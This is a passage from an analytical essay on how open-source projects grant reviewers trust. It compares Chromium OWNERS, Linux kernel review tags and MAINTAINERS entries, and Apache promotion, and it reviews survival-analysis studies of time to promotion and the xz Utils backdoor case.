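A year later, in July 2022, *Inactive OWNERS cleanup* (Hara, 2022) proposed removing another 85 names without giving the people listed a choice. Several developers objected that this would penalise people on parental or sick leave. Glen Robertson replied that putting an owner back was easy, while waiting for an absent one could add days to a review. Peter Boström pointed out that the 85 names were only about 1% of the total, and thought that spreading reviews more evenly and taking account of people's leave would reduce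 delays more. Nobody in the discussion measured how much delay the inactive owners caused.

Hara compromised with a new plan that covered 320 owners who had not committed or reviewed anything in Chromium for twelve months. Another owner had to check that each of them was not on leave. That is a large number given that Hara had removed about 500 inactive owners a year before. Removing owners is difficult partly because people treat a place in the OWNERS file as an honour. Robertson suggested a separate list for "amazing contributors", so that removing someone from OWNERS would not feel like a punishment.

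Chromium now regularly removes inactive owners, and those who were on leave can ask to return. Fellow owners can also remove someone who has fallen short of expectations for more than a quarter, after four weeks' notice. One of them uploads the change and copies in everyone concerned. If the owner being removed agrees, the change can be merged at once. Otherwise, the other owners have five working days to comment, and the change is merged if it has three approvals and no objections. Directories with fewer than four owners need votes from owners of the parent directory. Removing an owner is easier than removing an Apache committer, which a single committee member can block. A removed owner remains a Chromium committer.

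### Small territories

Dividing the code into small areas lets Chromium give people approval rights sooner. An engineer who has spent three months on captions may know that code well enough to approve changes to it while knowing nothing about how the browser stores passwords. An Apache committee that elects the same engineer usually has to trust them to keep to the code they know. But Chromium's limit applies only to approvals, so a bad change to the captions code could still crash the browser or open a security hole.

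Chromium prefers many directories with a few specific owners each over large directories with many owners. The drawback is that few people may know each area well. In Honda's discussion, Alexandre Courbot warned that a directory's only owner could step down when none of its contributors is eligible to take over, or could be overwhelmed for months by a sudden rise in changes. Nico Weber responded that "No code should have a single owner" and that every OWNERS file should have at least two entries.

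Hara's figures suggest that many files fell short of that. In July 2022, 4,531 files listed 6,850 names, an average of about 1.5 per file, down from 1.7 the year before. At least 24% of the files must therefore have listed fewer than two people. Some of these probably pointed to a list elsewhere, and owners of higher directories can usually step in. But those higher-level owners are likely to be overloaded, and Chromium warns authors that a change sent to them may wait a long time or get lost. The same person can appear in many files, so there were fewer than 6,850 owners.

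Spare capacity in one directory doesn't automatically help another. Suppose two directories have two owners each, and each owner can handle ten changes a week. If 30 changes a week arrive in the first directory and five in the second, the total is below the four owners' combined capacity of 40. But the first directory still falls behind by ten changes a week, while the second directory's owners have time for 15 more.

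When a Chromium owner is overloaded, another committer who knows the code does the detailed review, and the owner then takes a higher-level look. In the 2022 discussion, a developer, K. Moon, suggested that Gerrit record these as separate approvals, so that owners could accept the overall change without vouching for every line. That would make the detailed work easier to share, although someone would still have to understand the directory well enough to do it.

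### Reviewers on the payroll

Chromium is hard to compare with volunteer projects because most contributions come from Google. *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025) reports that the company made more than 100,000 commits in 2024, about 94% of all contributions. Most other contributions also come from companies. Igalia's *Doing Our Share for the Web in 2025* (2026) attributes 45.7% of the non-Google commits to Microsoft and 19.9% to Igalia itself, a consultancy that works on browsers for clients. The most active contributor not employed by a company involved in the project was a student in Google's Summer of Code programme, with 1.1%.

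These figures count commits rather than reviews. But people must make substantial changes to a directory before they can own it, so most owners are probably also paid to work on Chromium. A manager can make reviewing part of a paid owner's job, allow time for training and hire someone when a team is short of people. Chromium can reasonably ask paid reviewers to respond three times a day. An Apache project could adopt the same rule, but its volunteers would be free to ignore it.

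Even a well-funded project needs reviewers with local knowledge, and Honda described a shortage of owners in Chromium despite Google's resources. A volunteer project could adopt approval by directory or shadow reviews without hiring anyone. It would have more trouble requiring two committers to approve every outsider's change, because outsiders may write much of its code and its committers review in their spare time.

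## Linux kernel: review tags and maintainer entries

Anyone may offer a Reviewed-by tag for a Linux kernel patch. People become trusted reviewers without an election, as maintainers learn to rely on their tags. The MAINTAINERS file makes some of this trust official, but most of it is unwritten.

### What the tags record

A tag is a line such as "Reviewed-by: Ana Ruiz". Tags sit at the end of a patch's description and stay in the kernel's history after the merge. Linux kernel documentation defines about ten kinds, and four of them show who handled, tested or approved a patch:

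| Tag | Who gives it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | The author and everyone who passes the patch on | They have the right to submit the code, or they handled it on its way |
| Acked-by | Often the maintainer of the affected code, when someone else is handling the patch | They have at least looked at it and accept it |
| Tested-by | Anyone who has tried it | It worked in some environment |
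| Reviewed-by | Anyone who has done a technical review | They consider it fit for the kernel |

Reviewed-by has the strictest requirements of the review tags. Under the "Reviewer's statement of oversight", the reviewer declares that they have carried out a technical review to judge whether the patch is appropriate and ready for the mainline. They also declare that they have told the submitter about every problem or question and are satisfied with the answers. They state that they believe the patch is worthwhile, but they do not guarantee that it works. So a reviewer who points out a missing lock and gets no reply should not give the tag, even if the rest of the patch is good.

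The main purpose of Signed-off-by is legal. With this tag, the author certifies that they wrote the code or may otherwise submit it under an open-source licence. It is not a judgement of the code's quality. The tag was introduced to track who did what as patches passed through several layers of maintainers. Each person who forwards a patch adds another line, so the sign-offs show the route it took to Torvalds.

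An Acked-by tag is less formal than either, and a maintainer can create one from an email that reads "yep, looks good to me". It may also cover only part of a patch. If a patch changes both sound and network drivers, an acknowledgement from the network maintainer usually applies only to the network code. Anyone unsure which part a tag covers has to look up the original discussion.

Authors copy the tags they receive into the next version of the patch. If they have changed the patch substantially, they should remove the old Reviewed-by and Tested-by lines and normally mention the removal. Otherwise the history would show people approving code they had never seen.

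The documentation sets no test that reviewers must pass before maintainers trust their tags. The rules allow one maintainer to rely heavily on a reviewer whom the maintainer of another part of the kernel doesn't know.

### The MAINTAINERS file

MAINTAINERS is a long text file that divides the kernel into sections, from whole subsystems, such as networking, down to the driver for a single chip. A section for an imaginary temperature sensor might look like this:

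```
EXAMPLE TEMPERATURE SENSOR DRIVER
M:  Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
R:  Ben Okoro <ben@example.org>
L:  linux-sensors@example.org
S:  Maintained
F:  drivers/example/tempsensor.c
```

The file begins with a key to these letters, which Perches (2015) quoted in a mailing-list argument about what they meant. M: stands for "Mail patches to" and lists the maintainers. R: lists designated reviewers, whom submitters should copy on patches. S: gives the code's status. "Supported" means that someone is paid to look after the code, "Maintained" means that someone looks after it, though not necessarily for pay, and "Orphan" means that it has no maintainer. L: gives a mailing list, and F: gives the files or directories that the section covers.

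A script called get_maintainer compares the files in a patch with the F: lines in the MAINTAINERS file and prints the people and lists to write to. The submitter should expect comments within two or three weeks. According to the documentation, a submitter who receives none should check that the patch went to the right place, and should wait at least a week before sending a reminder.

An F: line resembles the scope of a Chromium OWNERS file, but an R: entry gives the person it names no power to approve anything. Thomas Gleixner, a senior maintainer, later explained that the entry is meant to ensure that this person receives the patches, and that everyone else is still welcome to review them.

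### Getting listed

The R: entry dates from 2014. Kernel developers had been discussing how hard it was to recruit and keep reviewers. Paul Walmsley pointed out that submitters also needed to know who the key reviewers were, and suggested recording their names for each subsystem. McKenney's commit *MAINTAINERS: Add "R:" designated-reviewers tag* added the entry, and a second commit named the first designated reviewer, for McKenney's own area. The entry helped modestly by sending patches to people willing to read them and giving those people some public credit.

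Adding someone to the MAINTAINERS file takes a patch, which goes through review like any other. Kim, the maintainer of zram, which compresses data in memory, proposed Sergey Senozhatsky in *zram: add Designated Reviewer for zram in MAINTAINERS*. Senozhatsky had long been contributing to zram and reviewing its patches, and Kim wanted him to go on helping as designated reviewer "unless he hates it". According to the sign-offs, the patch went from Kim to Andrew Morton, who collects memory-management changes, and then to Torvalds. Because Senozhatsky was already reviewing patches, the entry added no review capacity by itself.

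More recent additions follow the same pattern. In *MAINTAINERS: add Jann Horn as rmap reviewer*, Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management developer, cited Horn's contributions and his expertise in reverse mapping, the code that finds which programs are using a given piece of memory. He had asked Horn privately first. In June 2026 Stoakes proposed Lance Yang for the same code because of how well Yang had reviewed changes to it. Yang (2026) accepted publicly the next day with an Acked-by tag.

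None of these patches mentions a minimum period of service or number of reviews. The patches also depend on someone noticing the candidate, as an Apache election does. People can nominate themselves, but Christian Brauner observed in 2019 that they hesitate to because it might look like boasting. Gleixner added that maintainers ask people before listing them and that quite a few decline.

### Collecting patches or reviewing them

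A year after the R: entry appeared, hardly any sections used it. Jones (2015), in *MAINTAINERS: Start using the 'reviewer' (R) tag*, counted 1,046 maintainers and 22 reviewers in the file. Lee Jones, who maintained several groups of drivers, thought that many of the 1,046 were really reviewers. He proposed changing eleven M: lines to R: in his areas, including one that listed a company's support address instead of a person's.

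Jones defines reviewers as people who care about their part of the code and check patches so that nothing breaks. Maintainers usually do the same, but they also apply the patches to a branch, test them, send them up to Torvalds or another maintainer, and have the final say on what goes in. An engineer who checks all patches to a Samsung driver but leaves Jones to apply them would therefore be a reviewer.

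Krzysztof Kozlowski, one of the people Jones wanted to relabel, objected. He wrote that Samsung used the drivers in current and new products and kept extending them, and that his job included making sure nothing broke. Jones answered that he expected as much from any good reviewer, and complained that people were treating the change as a demotion. Javier Martinez Canillas thought the difference between a maintainer and a reviewer was how involved they were with a driver, whichever route its patches took. Joe Perches thought Jones was over-analysing. The file's key defines "Maintained" as someone looking after the code, and Perches didn't think that required sending it upstream.

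Both definitions are useful, but they cover different people. Jones counts the people who can move a patch towards the mainline, who are few and easily overloaded, while his critics count those who know a piece of code well enough to judge changes to it. A subsystem with one maintainer by Jones's definition and twenty by theirs may have plenty of expertise and still have a backlog of patches.

Jones and Perches did agree that the file exaggerated how many people were active. Perches believed most entries were vanity entries, typically left by someone who wrote a driver, listed themselves and then forgot about it. If he was right, fewer than half of the 1,046 were doing the job. Neither gave a count of the inactive ones.

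The question came up again in March 2026, over code that selects which memory the kernel frees first. Stoakes's patch *MAINTAINERS: update MGLRU entry to reflect current status* removed two maintainer (M:) lines, leaving Morton as the only maintainer, and added several reviewers (R:) "to reflect the reality on the ground". One person affected showed little sense of demotion this time, writing in the discussion with Stoakes that the move from M: to R: changed little in practice.

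### Keeping the tags meaningful

Wolfram Sang maintains I2C, the kernel's support for a simple connection between chips. In *Keeping reviews meaningful* (2019), he complained that reviewers in his area usually sent a review tag and nothing else. At the time, he was receiving more patches than he could handle alone.

He wanted reviewers to distinguish more clearly between Acked-by and Reviewed-by, to use Acked-by for trivial patches, and to add a sentence or two about what they had checked. He thought maintainers should constructively criticise reviews that fell short. He admitted that this was difficult, because the kernel needed reviewers so badly that maintainers could hardly be picky.

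Leon Romanovsky predicted that the extra sentence would lead to fewer reviews without improving them. He argued that a maintainer who doesn't trust a stranger's tag has no reason to trust the stranger's description of the review either. Sang replied that he trusted newcomers to have done the work but wanted to know which parts of a patch they had covered. He had the same question about experts. If Linus Walleij approved a patch, Sang was sure that its GPIO code (which controls a chip's individual pins) was sound, but he couldn't tell whether Walleij had also had time to check the locking. Three reviewers who gave only a tag might all have read the same half of a patch.

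Jan Kara agreed that reviewers should mention the parts they were unsure of, but saw no way to enforce it. People also tend to underestimate how much they don't know, so the maintainer has to judge the review anyway. He cited Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 filesystem and tends to ignore replies containing only a Reviewed-by tag from people who haven't yet found bugs in review. That is a stricter test of reviewing skill than anything in Apache's general criteria. It is also unwritten and applied by one maintainer, so a newcomer could easily send ext4 tags for months without realising that they were being ignored.

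Ts'o applied the same approach to acknowledgements. He said that after he announced he would ignore a bare Acked-by from someone he didn't know, someone "yelled at" him for not following the documented process. He proposed rewording the documentation so that Acked-by would mean agreement from a maintainer or reviewer of the relevant code. Walmsley, who had suggested the R: entry five years earlier, wanted "reviewer" in that definition to mean someone with an R: entry.

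Several maintainers thought Walmsley's idea went too far. Kara called it unnecessary bureaucracy that would put off reviewers outside the core group, whose reviews had some value even if they were less thorough. Jiri Kosina conceded that people sometimes hand out tags just to get their names into the kernel's history, but he didn't think limiting tags to a "MAINTAINERS club" would attract better reviewers. The reluctance to accept R: entries is another argument against the idea, because a rule that recognised only listed reviewers would ignore reviews from people who review well but don't want the title.

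The participants didn't agree on what the existing tags meant. Julia Lawall asked which tag to use for a bug fix that seemed right when she looked at it but that she hadn't tested extensively. Kara said no such tag existed and questioned whether anybody needed one. James Bottomley said the tag was Reviewed-by.

Tags also miss some reviewing, so a patch without them may have had several readers. Geert Uytterhoeven said that he and many others skim patches on the mailing lists and reply only if they spot a problem. Mark Brown pointed out that it is much easier to report a fault than to declare that a patch has none.

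Jonathan Cameron, another maintainer, said he checks a newcomer's hardware settings against the manufacturer's data sheets, but not those from someone with a record of being careful. He always reads core code carefully because mistakes there can spread. If one of his very good reviewers has already approved some new code, though, he reads it much more superficially. Gleixner worked the same way and thought most maintainers did.

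Cameron's habit shows how an informal promotion can add review capacity. Suppose a maintainer has 12 hours a week to review patches, and each takes an hour, or 15 minutes if a trusted reviewer has approved it. Without trusted reviewers, the maintainer can handle 12 patches a week. If trusted reviewers approve half the patches, the average falls to 37.5 minutes and the maintainer can handle about 19. Tags from people the maintainer doesn't know save no time. The calculation assumes that the trusted reviews are good enough to justify the quicker reading.

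Someone has to establish that trust first. Sang recruited people to maintain single drivers, and had to check how each active recruit reviewed. Some recruits later disappeared. Walleij looked through the code's history for people who had recently changed it, copied them in on new patches, and encouraged those who seemed to know a driver well to add themselves to MAINTAINERS. He wished get_maintainer could find such people, but thought doing so would take real intelligence instead of pattern-matching.

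Gleixner opposed inventing more tags because he thought they would only create an illusion of objectivity. People would still interpret them in their own way, and he preferred to accept that and use common sense. He and Olof Johansson also insisted that a maintainer who commits a patch is responsible for it, even after relying on someone else's review. Maintainers therefore have good reason to be careful about whose tags they trust.

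### How many changes carry a review tag

LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, counts the tags in each release. The first two rows below come from LWN's reports on 6.15 and 6.16, and the others from Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026) and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026).

| Release | Date | Commits with Reviewed-by | Commits with Tested-by |
|---|---|---|---|
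| 6.15 | May 2025 | 50.2% | 9.7% |
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 51.4% | 9.4% |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 56% | 10% |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 54% | 9.4% |

Of the 14,251 non-merge commits in Linux 7.0, about 7,700 (54%) had at least one Reviewed-by tag and roughly 6,500 had none. In Chromium, where Gerrit enforces approval, a gap of that size would mean that the rules had broken down. It is harder to interpret in the kernel, because maintainers who read a patch and apply it often add only their sign-off, which, as Cameron noted, doesn't show how closely they looked. Acked-by tags aren't counted either. The 54% also includes any cursory tags that Sang and Ts'o would have liked to discount. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how often people record reviews than of how well they review.

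Review credits are spread widely, though some people review many patches. The 14 most active reviewers of Linux 7.0 accounted for about a fifth of its review credits. In the 70 days of the 6.19 cycle, Charles Keepax reviewed 310 commits, mostly to sound drivers, an average of more than four a day, including weekends. Simon Horman reviewed networking patches at a similar rate for 6.15.

### What maintainers owe, and how entries end

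As of Linux 7.0, the kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* describes the duties that come with an M: entry for a driver or other small part of the kernel. Most maintainers are of this kind. They must review every patch that touches only their driver, however trivial, but if several maintainers share the job, a tag or comments from one of them are enough. They may choose whether to review patches that change many drivers at once. They must also follow the subsystem's mailing list and make sure severe bugs, such as crashes and data loss, are fixed in good time.

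Driver maintainers have between two working days, in networking, and a few weeks, in slower subsystems, to reply to a patch. A driver may get only one patch a month, but the subsystem maintainer might oversee a hundred drivers and can't wait long for each one. A driver maintainer who needs more time should reply with the date they expect to finish the review.

The maintainer is usually the code's author, if they have the time and interest to look after it. The guide considers it a red flag if a candidate wrote none of the code or has never emailed the list. It also recommends at least two maintainers for any piece of code, partly so that people can take holidays and partly to train new ones. Maintainers have to be human, because nobody can build trust with a mailing list, so the support address in Jones's patch could not have kept its M: line under this rule.

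Subsystem maintainers may remove inactive maintainers. Those who played an important part are moved to a separate file, CREDITS. Baghdasaryan's *MAINTAINERS: move inactive maintainer to CREDITS* (2026) moved Kent Overstreet there. According to the guide, removal should not be seen as a punishment. Inactive maintainers create extra work, since developers must keep copying them in and the subsystem maintainer has to work out how to get an answer. Subsystem maintainers may also delete a driver that nobody looks after, and refuse new code from companies that repeatedly neglect their duties. Apache and Chromium don't appear to have a sanction like this against companies.

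Entries also end for ordinary reasons. The commits in *History log of /linux/CREDITS* for late 2026 record a maintainer's retirement and two drivers left without a maintainer because nobody had access to the hardware. After the maintainer of some security code died, three people volunteered to take over with their employers' support. Stoakes (2024) gave up his entry as a reviewer for one part of memory management because he no longer had time to review consistently.

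In November 2026 Stoakes, who had brought in Horn and Yang, stepped back from memory-management reviewing more generally. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that he blamed the time he was losing to poor AI-written patches, along with a shortage of people.

### The three systems side by side

Each kernel maintainer decides whether to trust a reviewer, and two maintainers can disagree about the same person. An Apache committer or a Chromium owner, by contrast, has a formal status that doesn't depend on one maintainer's opinion. The last column therefore covers both the informal trust and the MAINTAINERS entry that sometimes follows it.

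| | Apache committer | Chromium owner | Kernel reviewer or maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants trust | The PMC, by vote | The directory's existing owners, by consensus | Individual maintainers, informally; a merged patch to MAINTAINERS makes it official |
| Scope | Usually the whole project | A directory and its subdirectories | Whatever a maintainer trusts the person to judge; for an entry, the files it lists |
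| Evidence | Contributions and conduct towards others | Substantial changes to the directory and good reviews | Having written the code, or a record of useful reviews |
| Minimum time | None across the foundation; three months in Airflow | Three months as a committer | None |
| How it lapses | Status is permanent, though some projects withdraw access after long inactivity | Chromium removes inactive owners; fellow owners can remove those who fall short | The person steps down, or a subsystem maintainer removes an inactive entry |

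## How long promotion takes and what the wait protects against

Promotion usually takes longer than Chromium's three-month minimum. The student who joined Apache Pluto needed a year, and most newcomers never get commit rights.

Researchers have used mailing lists and repository histories to measure how long promotion takes in hundreds of projects. Most of their medians fall between four months and a year. These figures are not fully comparable, because some studies measure the time until a person gets permission to commit and others measure the time until a person makes a certain share of the commits. None of the studies measures how long a person takes to become good at reviewing.

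### Counting the people who are still waiting

A project's average time to promotion leaves out everyone it never promoted. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods that includes them. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after treatment, and engineers to study how long parts last. For open-source projects, it measures the time until promotion, so "surviving" means continuing without being promoted.

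The hazard rate is the chance that someone who is still waiting gets promoted in the next month. If four of 200 newcomers become committers in their first month, the hazard that month is 4 in 200, or 2%. Another 50 of the 200 joined so recently that the records end before their second month, so they count only towards the first. Statisticians call such people censored. Without them and the four new committers, 146 people remain in the calculation for the second month. If three of them become committers that month, the hazard is 3 in 146, or 2.1%.

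The chance of still waiting after two months is then 0.98 × 0.979, or about 96%, so about 4% of newcomers are promoted within two months. Dividing the seven promotions by 200 would give 3.5%, which is too low because it counts the 50 recent arrivals as not promoted within two months.

To find out what goes with a higher or lower hazard, researchers often fit a Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

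Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard after t months, and each X is a fact about the person or the project, such as how many commits the person has written. Raising X₁ by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(β₁), called the hazard ratio. For example, a β₁ of 0.27 gives a hazard ratio of 1.31, which raises a 1% monthly chance of promotion to 1.31%. The hazard ratio measures a correlation, so it doesn't prove that X₁ causes promotion.

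### Time to the commit right

Bird and colleagues (2007), in *Open Borders?*, used survival analysis to study the time from a person's first mailing-list message to their first commit to the repository in three projects: the Apache web server, the Postgres database and the Python programming language. Among people who had not yet made a commit, the chance of making one rose with time in the project, peaked and then declined. Technical skill and social reputation both affected that chance, and in Apache and Python a history of submitting patches had a very strong effect.

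Tan and colleagues repeated the exercise on 734 newer, popular GitHub projects and found that typically fewer than 2% of developers who started without the commit right ever gained it. That is close to the share in the six Apache projects that Gharehyazie's team studied, but the figure is rough because of how Tan's team identified committers. Git records both the author of each commit and the person who committed it, and the team assumed that anyone named as a committer had the commit right. One of GitHub's ways of merging doesn't record the committer reliably, so some ordinary contributors probably look like committers. This may help explain why committers appeared to make up about 30% of developers when so few outsiders became one. Others will have been founders or employees who had the right from the start.

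The researchers therefore chose two projects for closer study whose merging practices leave better records. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, is run by its community. Terraform, which sets up servers and other infrastructure from written instructions, is led by a company, HashiCorp. In Node.js, 125 of 2,666 candidates gained the commit right, after a median of five months. In Terraform, 98 of 975 did, after a median of ten months. Both shares are well above 2%, so these projects are unusually open to outsiders. The promotion dates are also fairly reliable. The team could check 62 of the Node.js promotions against the project's own list of collaborators, and 57 matched.

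These are the main hazard ratios:

| Measure | Node.js | Terraform |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the person's pull requests that the project merged | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| Commits written | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Pull requests reviewed | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Employed by a company | 0.92 (not significant) | 1.70 |
| Number of developers in the community | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The table shows that people who reviewed more had a better chance of promotion in both projects, even after allowing for how much code they wrote. The measure counts reviews without assessing their quality. The units differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show that merged pull requests matter more than reviews.

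The last row is worrying for a project that is gaining contributors, because each person's chance of promotion fell as the community grew. Gharehyazie and colleagues described a similar gap at Apache, where the number of committers typically grows in proportion to a project's size while the number of people on its mailing list grows exponentially.

In Node.js, people who posted more offensive comments were more likely to become committers, with a hazard ratio of 1.14, which is awkward for projects that promise to select for good behaviour. The researchers suggest that many leading developers are blunt. The model also didn't include each person's total number of comments, so the result may reflect that people who comment a lot post more of every kind.

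### Whether a newcomer's chances really fall

In both projects, a contributor's chance of promotion fell from the start, gradually in Node.js and steeply over the first ten months in Terraform. Neither showed the early rise that Bird's team had found. Tan and colleagues concluded that newcomers to today's leading projects need strong technical skills when they arrive, that trust becomes harder to win over time, and that communities do little to develop people who lack those skills at first.

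The hazard can fall without any of that. For example, a project might have 1,000 newcomers, of whom 100 are strong candidates with a steady 10% chance of promotion each month and 900 have no chance, perhaps because they wanted to fix one bug and leave. In the first month the project promotes ten of the 1,000, a hazard of 1%. By the twelfth month only about 31 strong candidates are still waiting, and the project promotes three people from a pool of about 930, a hazard of 0.3%. The hazard has fallen by two thirds because most of the strong candidates have already been promoted, although no individual's chance has changed.

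The way the study counted people makes this more likely. Anyone the project hadn't promoted stayed in the pool until the researchers collected their data in October 2022, even if they had stopped contributing years before. Someone who sent Node.js one fix in 2016 and never came back would count as a candidate who had failed to win trust for six years.

Half of Terraform's promotions came after ten months or more, when the steep part of the fall was over. This also fits poorly with the idea that newcomers must impress early or not at all.

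The data don't rule out the researchers' explanation, and both explanations could be partly true. A fairer test would include only people who were active in a given month and compare contributors with similar records. Until someone runs that test, the falling chance of promotion is a weak reason for a project to give up on a contributor who has been around for two years.

The rise that Bird's team found suggests that people's own chances of promotion improved during their first months, unless weaker candidates dropped out of the count sooner. Strong candidates leaving the pool can only lower the hazard. A rise would make sense if committers need time to form an opinion of someone. Tan's team may have missed it because many GitHub users' first recorded activity in a project is a finished pull request, whereas people on a mailing list often talk before they send any code.

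### Time to a share of the commits

Other researchers measure how long newcomers take to join the core, which they define as the smallest group of people who together wrote 80% of a project's commits. Joining requires no vote or approval. If three people wrote 400, 250 and 200 of a project's 1,000 commits and dozens of others wrote a few each, those three are the core. A newcomer who writes 63 commits joins them, because the total is then 1,063 and the three original members' 850 falls just short of 80%. If the project had ten times as many commits, split the same way, the newcomer would need 626. The wait therefore depends heavily on how many commits the project already has.

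*Do Good, Stay Longer?* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) applied this definition to 375 projects, about half of which have a social mission, such as helping health workers track disease outbreaks. Of 92,721 contributors, 8,812 joined the core after the project's first 12 weeks. They took a median of 28 weeks to join after first interacting with the project, with a range of 12 to 312 weeks. About 5% of contributors to conventional projects had joined the core a year after their first commit, compared with about 7% in the social-mission projects.

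Few of them seem to have had direct commit access before they joined the core. The researchers found it for 3.2% of people in conventional projects and 13.4% in the others. Both figures may be too low, because the records probably miss a good deal. In conventional projects, the researchers found an earlier merged pull request for only 53% of people, yet the rest must also have got their commits in somehow.

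The study's most surprising result is that contributors who started slowly reached the core sooner. Those whose activity was low at first and rose towards the end took a median of 21 weeks, while those who began with a burst of activity took 51 weeks in social-mission projects and 60 in conventional ones. Ouf and colleagues suggest that newcomers benefit from getting to know a project before making major contributions.

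That may be good advice, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers drew the curves. They stretched or squeezed each person's history, from first interaction to entry into the core, to the same length. Suppose two people are both quiet at first and then write a lot of code around week 12. One reaches the threshold in week 14, so her burst comes near the end of her history and she looks like a slow starter. The other falls slightly short, continues at a gentler pace and reaches it in week 60. His burst comes a fifth of the way through his history, so he looks like someone who began intensively. They behaved in almost the same way for the first 14 weeks, but were put in different groups because he took longer to reach the threshold.

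Mentoring might shorten the wait. *Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) compared 2,001 people who entered projects through organised events with 2,001 who found their own way in. Some events, such as Google Summer of Code, give each newcomer a mentor for about three months. Others, such as Hacktoberfest, use game-like rewards to encourage short bursts of contributions. The researchers paired people from the same project who had made similar numbers of commits, and included only newcomers with at least three commits.

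Of the event participants, 12.1% reached the core, in a median of 7.5 months, compared with 9.6% of the others, in a median of nine months. People with mentors had the highest rate, at 14%. These differences are modest and may have other causes, since the pairing can't account for motivation or earlier experience. It also matches people on commits, which determine core status, so some of the gap may come from event participants joining when their projects were younger and the threshold was lower.

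The study's numbers are also inconsistent. Its overall rates imply about 430 core contributors, but its rates for different patterns of early activity imply about 810. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its exact size.

### Why the clocks disagree

Each of these studies starts and stops its clock at a different point:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median among those who got there |
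|---|---|---|---|
| Gharehyazie and colleagues, six Apache projects | First mailing-list activity | First commit to the repository | Four months to almost a year |
| Tan and colleagues, Node.js and Terraform | First activity of any kind | First commit made with the commit right | Five and ten months |
| Ouf and colleagues, 375 projects | First interaction | Joining the group that wrote 80% of commits | 28 weeks |
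| Ouf and Guizani, 330 projects | First commit | Joining the group that wrote 80% of commits | 7.5 months through events, nine without |

A prolific contributor whose patches are all merged by someone else can belong to the core without having the power to approve changes. A new committer who mostly reviews may never write enough to enter the core, and so would not appear in the last two studies.

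Even the commit right is an uncertain sign that someone reviews code. The measured wait ends when a person first uses the right, which may be some time after it was granted, and they may only be committing their own work. In Kubernetes and other projects where software merges changes, the repository history may not show who gained the power to approve them. A study of trusted reviewers would do better to use the date someone's name was added to an OWNERS file, or the date their approval first allowed a change to be merged.

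The medians also cover only the people who were promoted, who in Node.js were fewer than 5% of the candidates. Even where the median is five months, a newcomer will probably never get commit rights. To plan, a project needs to know how many of this year's newcomers will be reviewing changes next year, and that depends at least as much on the share who are promoted as on how quickly they are promoted.

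### Rank and competence

Learning a large program takes longer than most of these waits, judging by evidence on writing code. Zhou and Mockus (2010) studied how developers master a software project by measuring how many tasks they completed each month. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number stopped rising within a few months, while in a large one it kept rising for up to a year.

A wait of five to ten months looks about right on that measure, but when the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, productivity kept rising for the whole three years they measured. Developers' tasks also became steadily more important to customers, the team and the rest of the system over that time. A developer who completes as many tasks as everyone else after six months may still be doing the easier ones.

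Reviewers often need the knowledge that takes longest to acquire. An owner who approves a new database for Chromium has to understand how it will affect the rest of the browser, and a few months of small fixes in one directory give little practice at that. The importance of a developer's tasks also depends partly on what colleagues are willing to hand over, so the three-year rise may reflect growing trust as well as growing skill.

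Studies of reviewing mostly compare people with different amounts of experience. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) summarises several of them. Kononenko and colleagues found fewer bugs in changes that experienced reviewers had examined. In a survey of the Mozilla project, which makes the Firefox browser, almost all developers agreed that experience affects review quality.

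The evidence is less clear on which kind of experience helps. One study in that summary found that general coding experience contributed most to the usefulness of a reviewer's comments, while having written or reviewed the same file before made no significant difference. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) found that experience with the file did matter, but more wasn't always better. The most experienced quarter of reviewers made 160 useful comments and 126 that weren't, so 56% were useful. Reviewers with low to medium experience made significantly more useful comments than useless ones, but the most experienced did not. Senior reviewers may get harder changes, so this doesn't show that they are worse at the job.

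These studies measure experience by work done, such as files written or changes reviewed. People do that work at different rates, so the studies don't show how many months someone needs before they are ready to review. A candidate who completes 30 shadow reviews with feedback in three months has probably learned more about reviewing than one who has sent in a patch every few weeks for two years, but only the second would satisfy a rule based on length of service.

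### Two years of good behaviour

A long wait might still protect a project from people who mean it harm. The best-known test of that idea is xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and without pay. The project's public mailing list and repository preserve most of what happened:

- **October 2021.** Someone using the name Jia Tan sends a small patch to the mailing list. More follow over the next months, and Collin accepts them.
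- **April to June 2022.** Several accounts with little other history complain that the project is moving too slowly and press Collin to take on another maintainer. In June he replies that long-term mental health problems have limited what he can do, that the project is an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan may have a bigger role in future.
- **December 2022.** Jia Tan is committing directly to the repository.
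- **March 2023.** Jia Tan publishes a release of the software for the first time.
- **February 2024.** Jia Tan publishes a version that contains a hidden backdoor.
- **29 March 2024.** Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had been looking into an odd slowdown on a test system, reveals the backdoor publicly. It had reached some test versions of Linux distributions but few of the stable ones that most people run.

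Jia Tan took about 14 months to get from a first patch to direct commits, and another 14 to abuse the position. The first wait is longer than any of the medians above and slightly longer than the Pluto student's, so a required minimum of six months, or even a year, would not have delayed the promotion.

The wait did have some effect. The accounts that pressed Collin were probably working with Jia Tan, and if so, the delay hindered the attackers enough that they tried to shorten it. Waiting also gives a project time to notice people who are careless, quarrelsome or quick to lose interest, who are far more common than patient saboteurs. But someone who is deliberately building a good record will look much like a model contributor, and Jia Tan's attack included months of the useful work that PMCs take as a sign of commitment.

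Making everyone wait longer would mostly remove honest people, because an attacker with a salary and a plan can outlast most volunteers. In the events study, half of the newcomers who had joined on their own left within 4.8 months. If they kept leaving at that rate, 42 out of 100 would remain after six months, 18 after a year and three after two years. A two-year minimum would have delayed Jia Tan's commit rights by only about ten months. Good candidates for promotion surely stay longer than the typical newcomer, so a real project would lose a smaller share of them.

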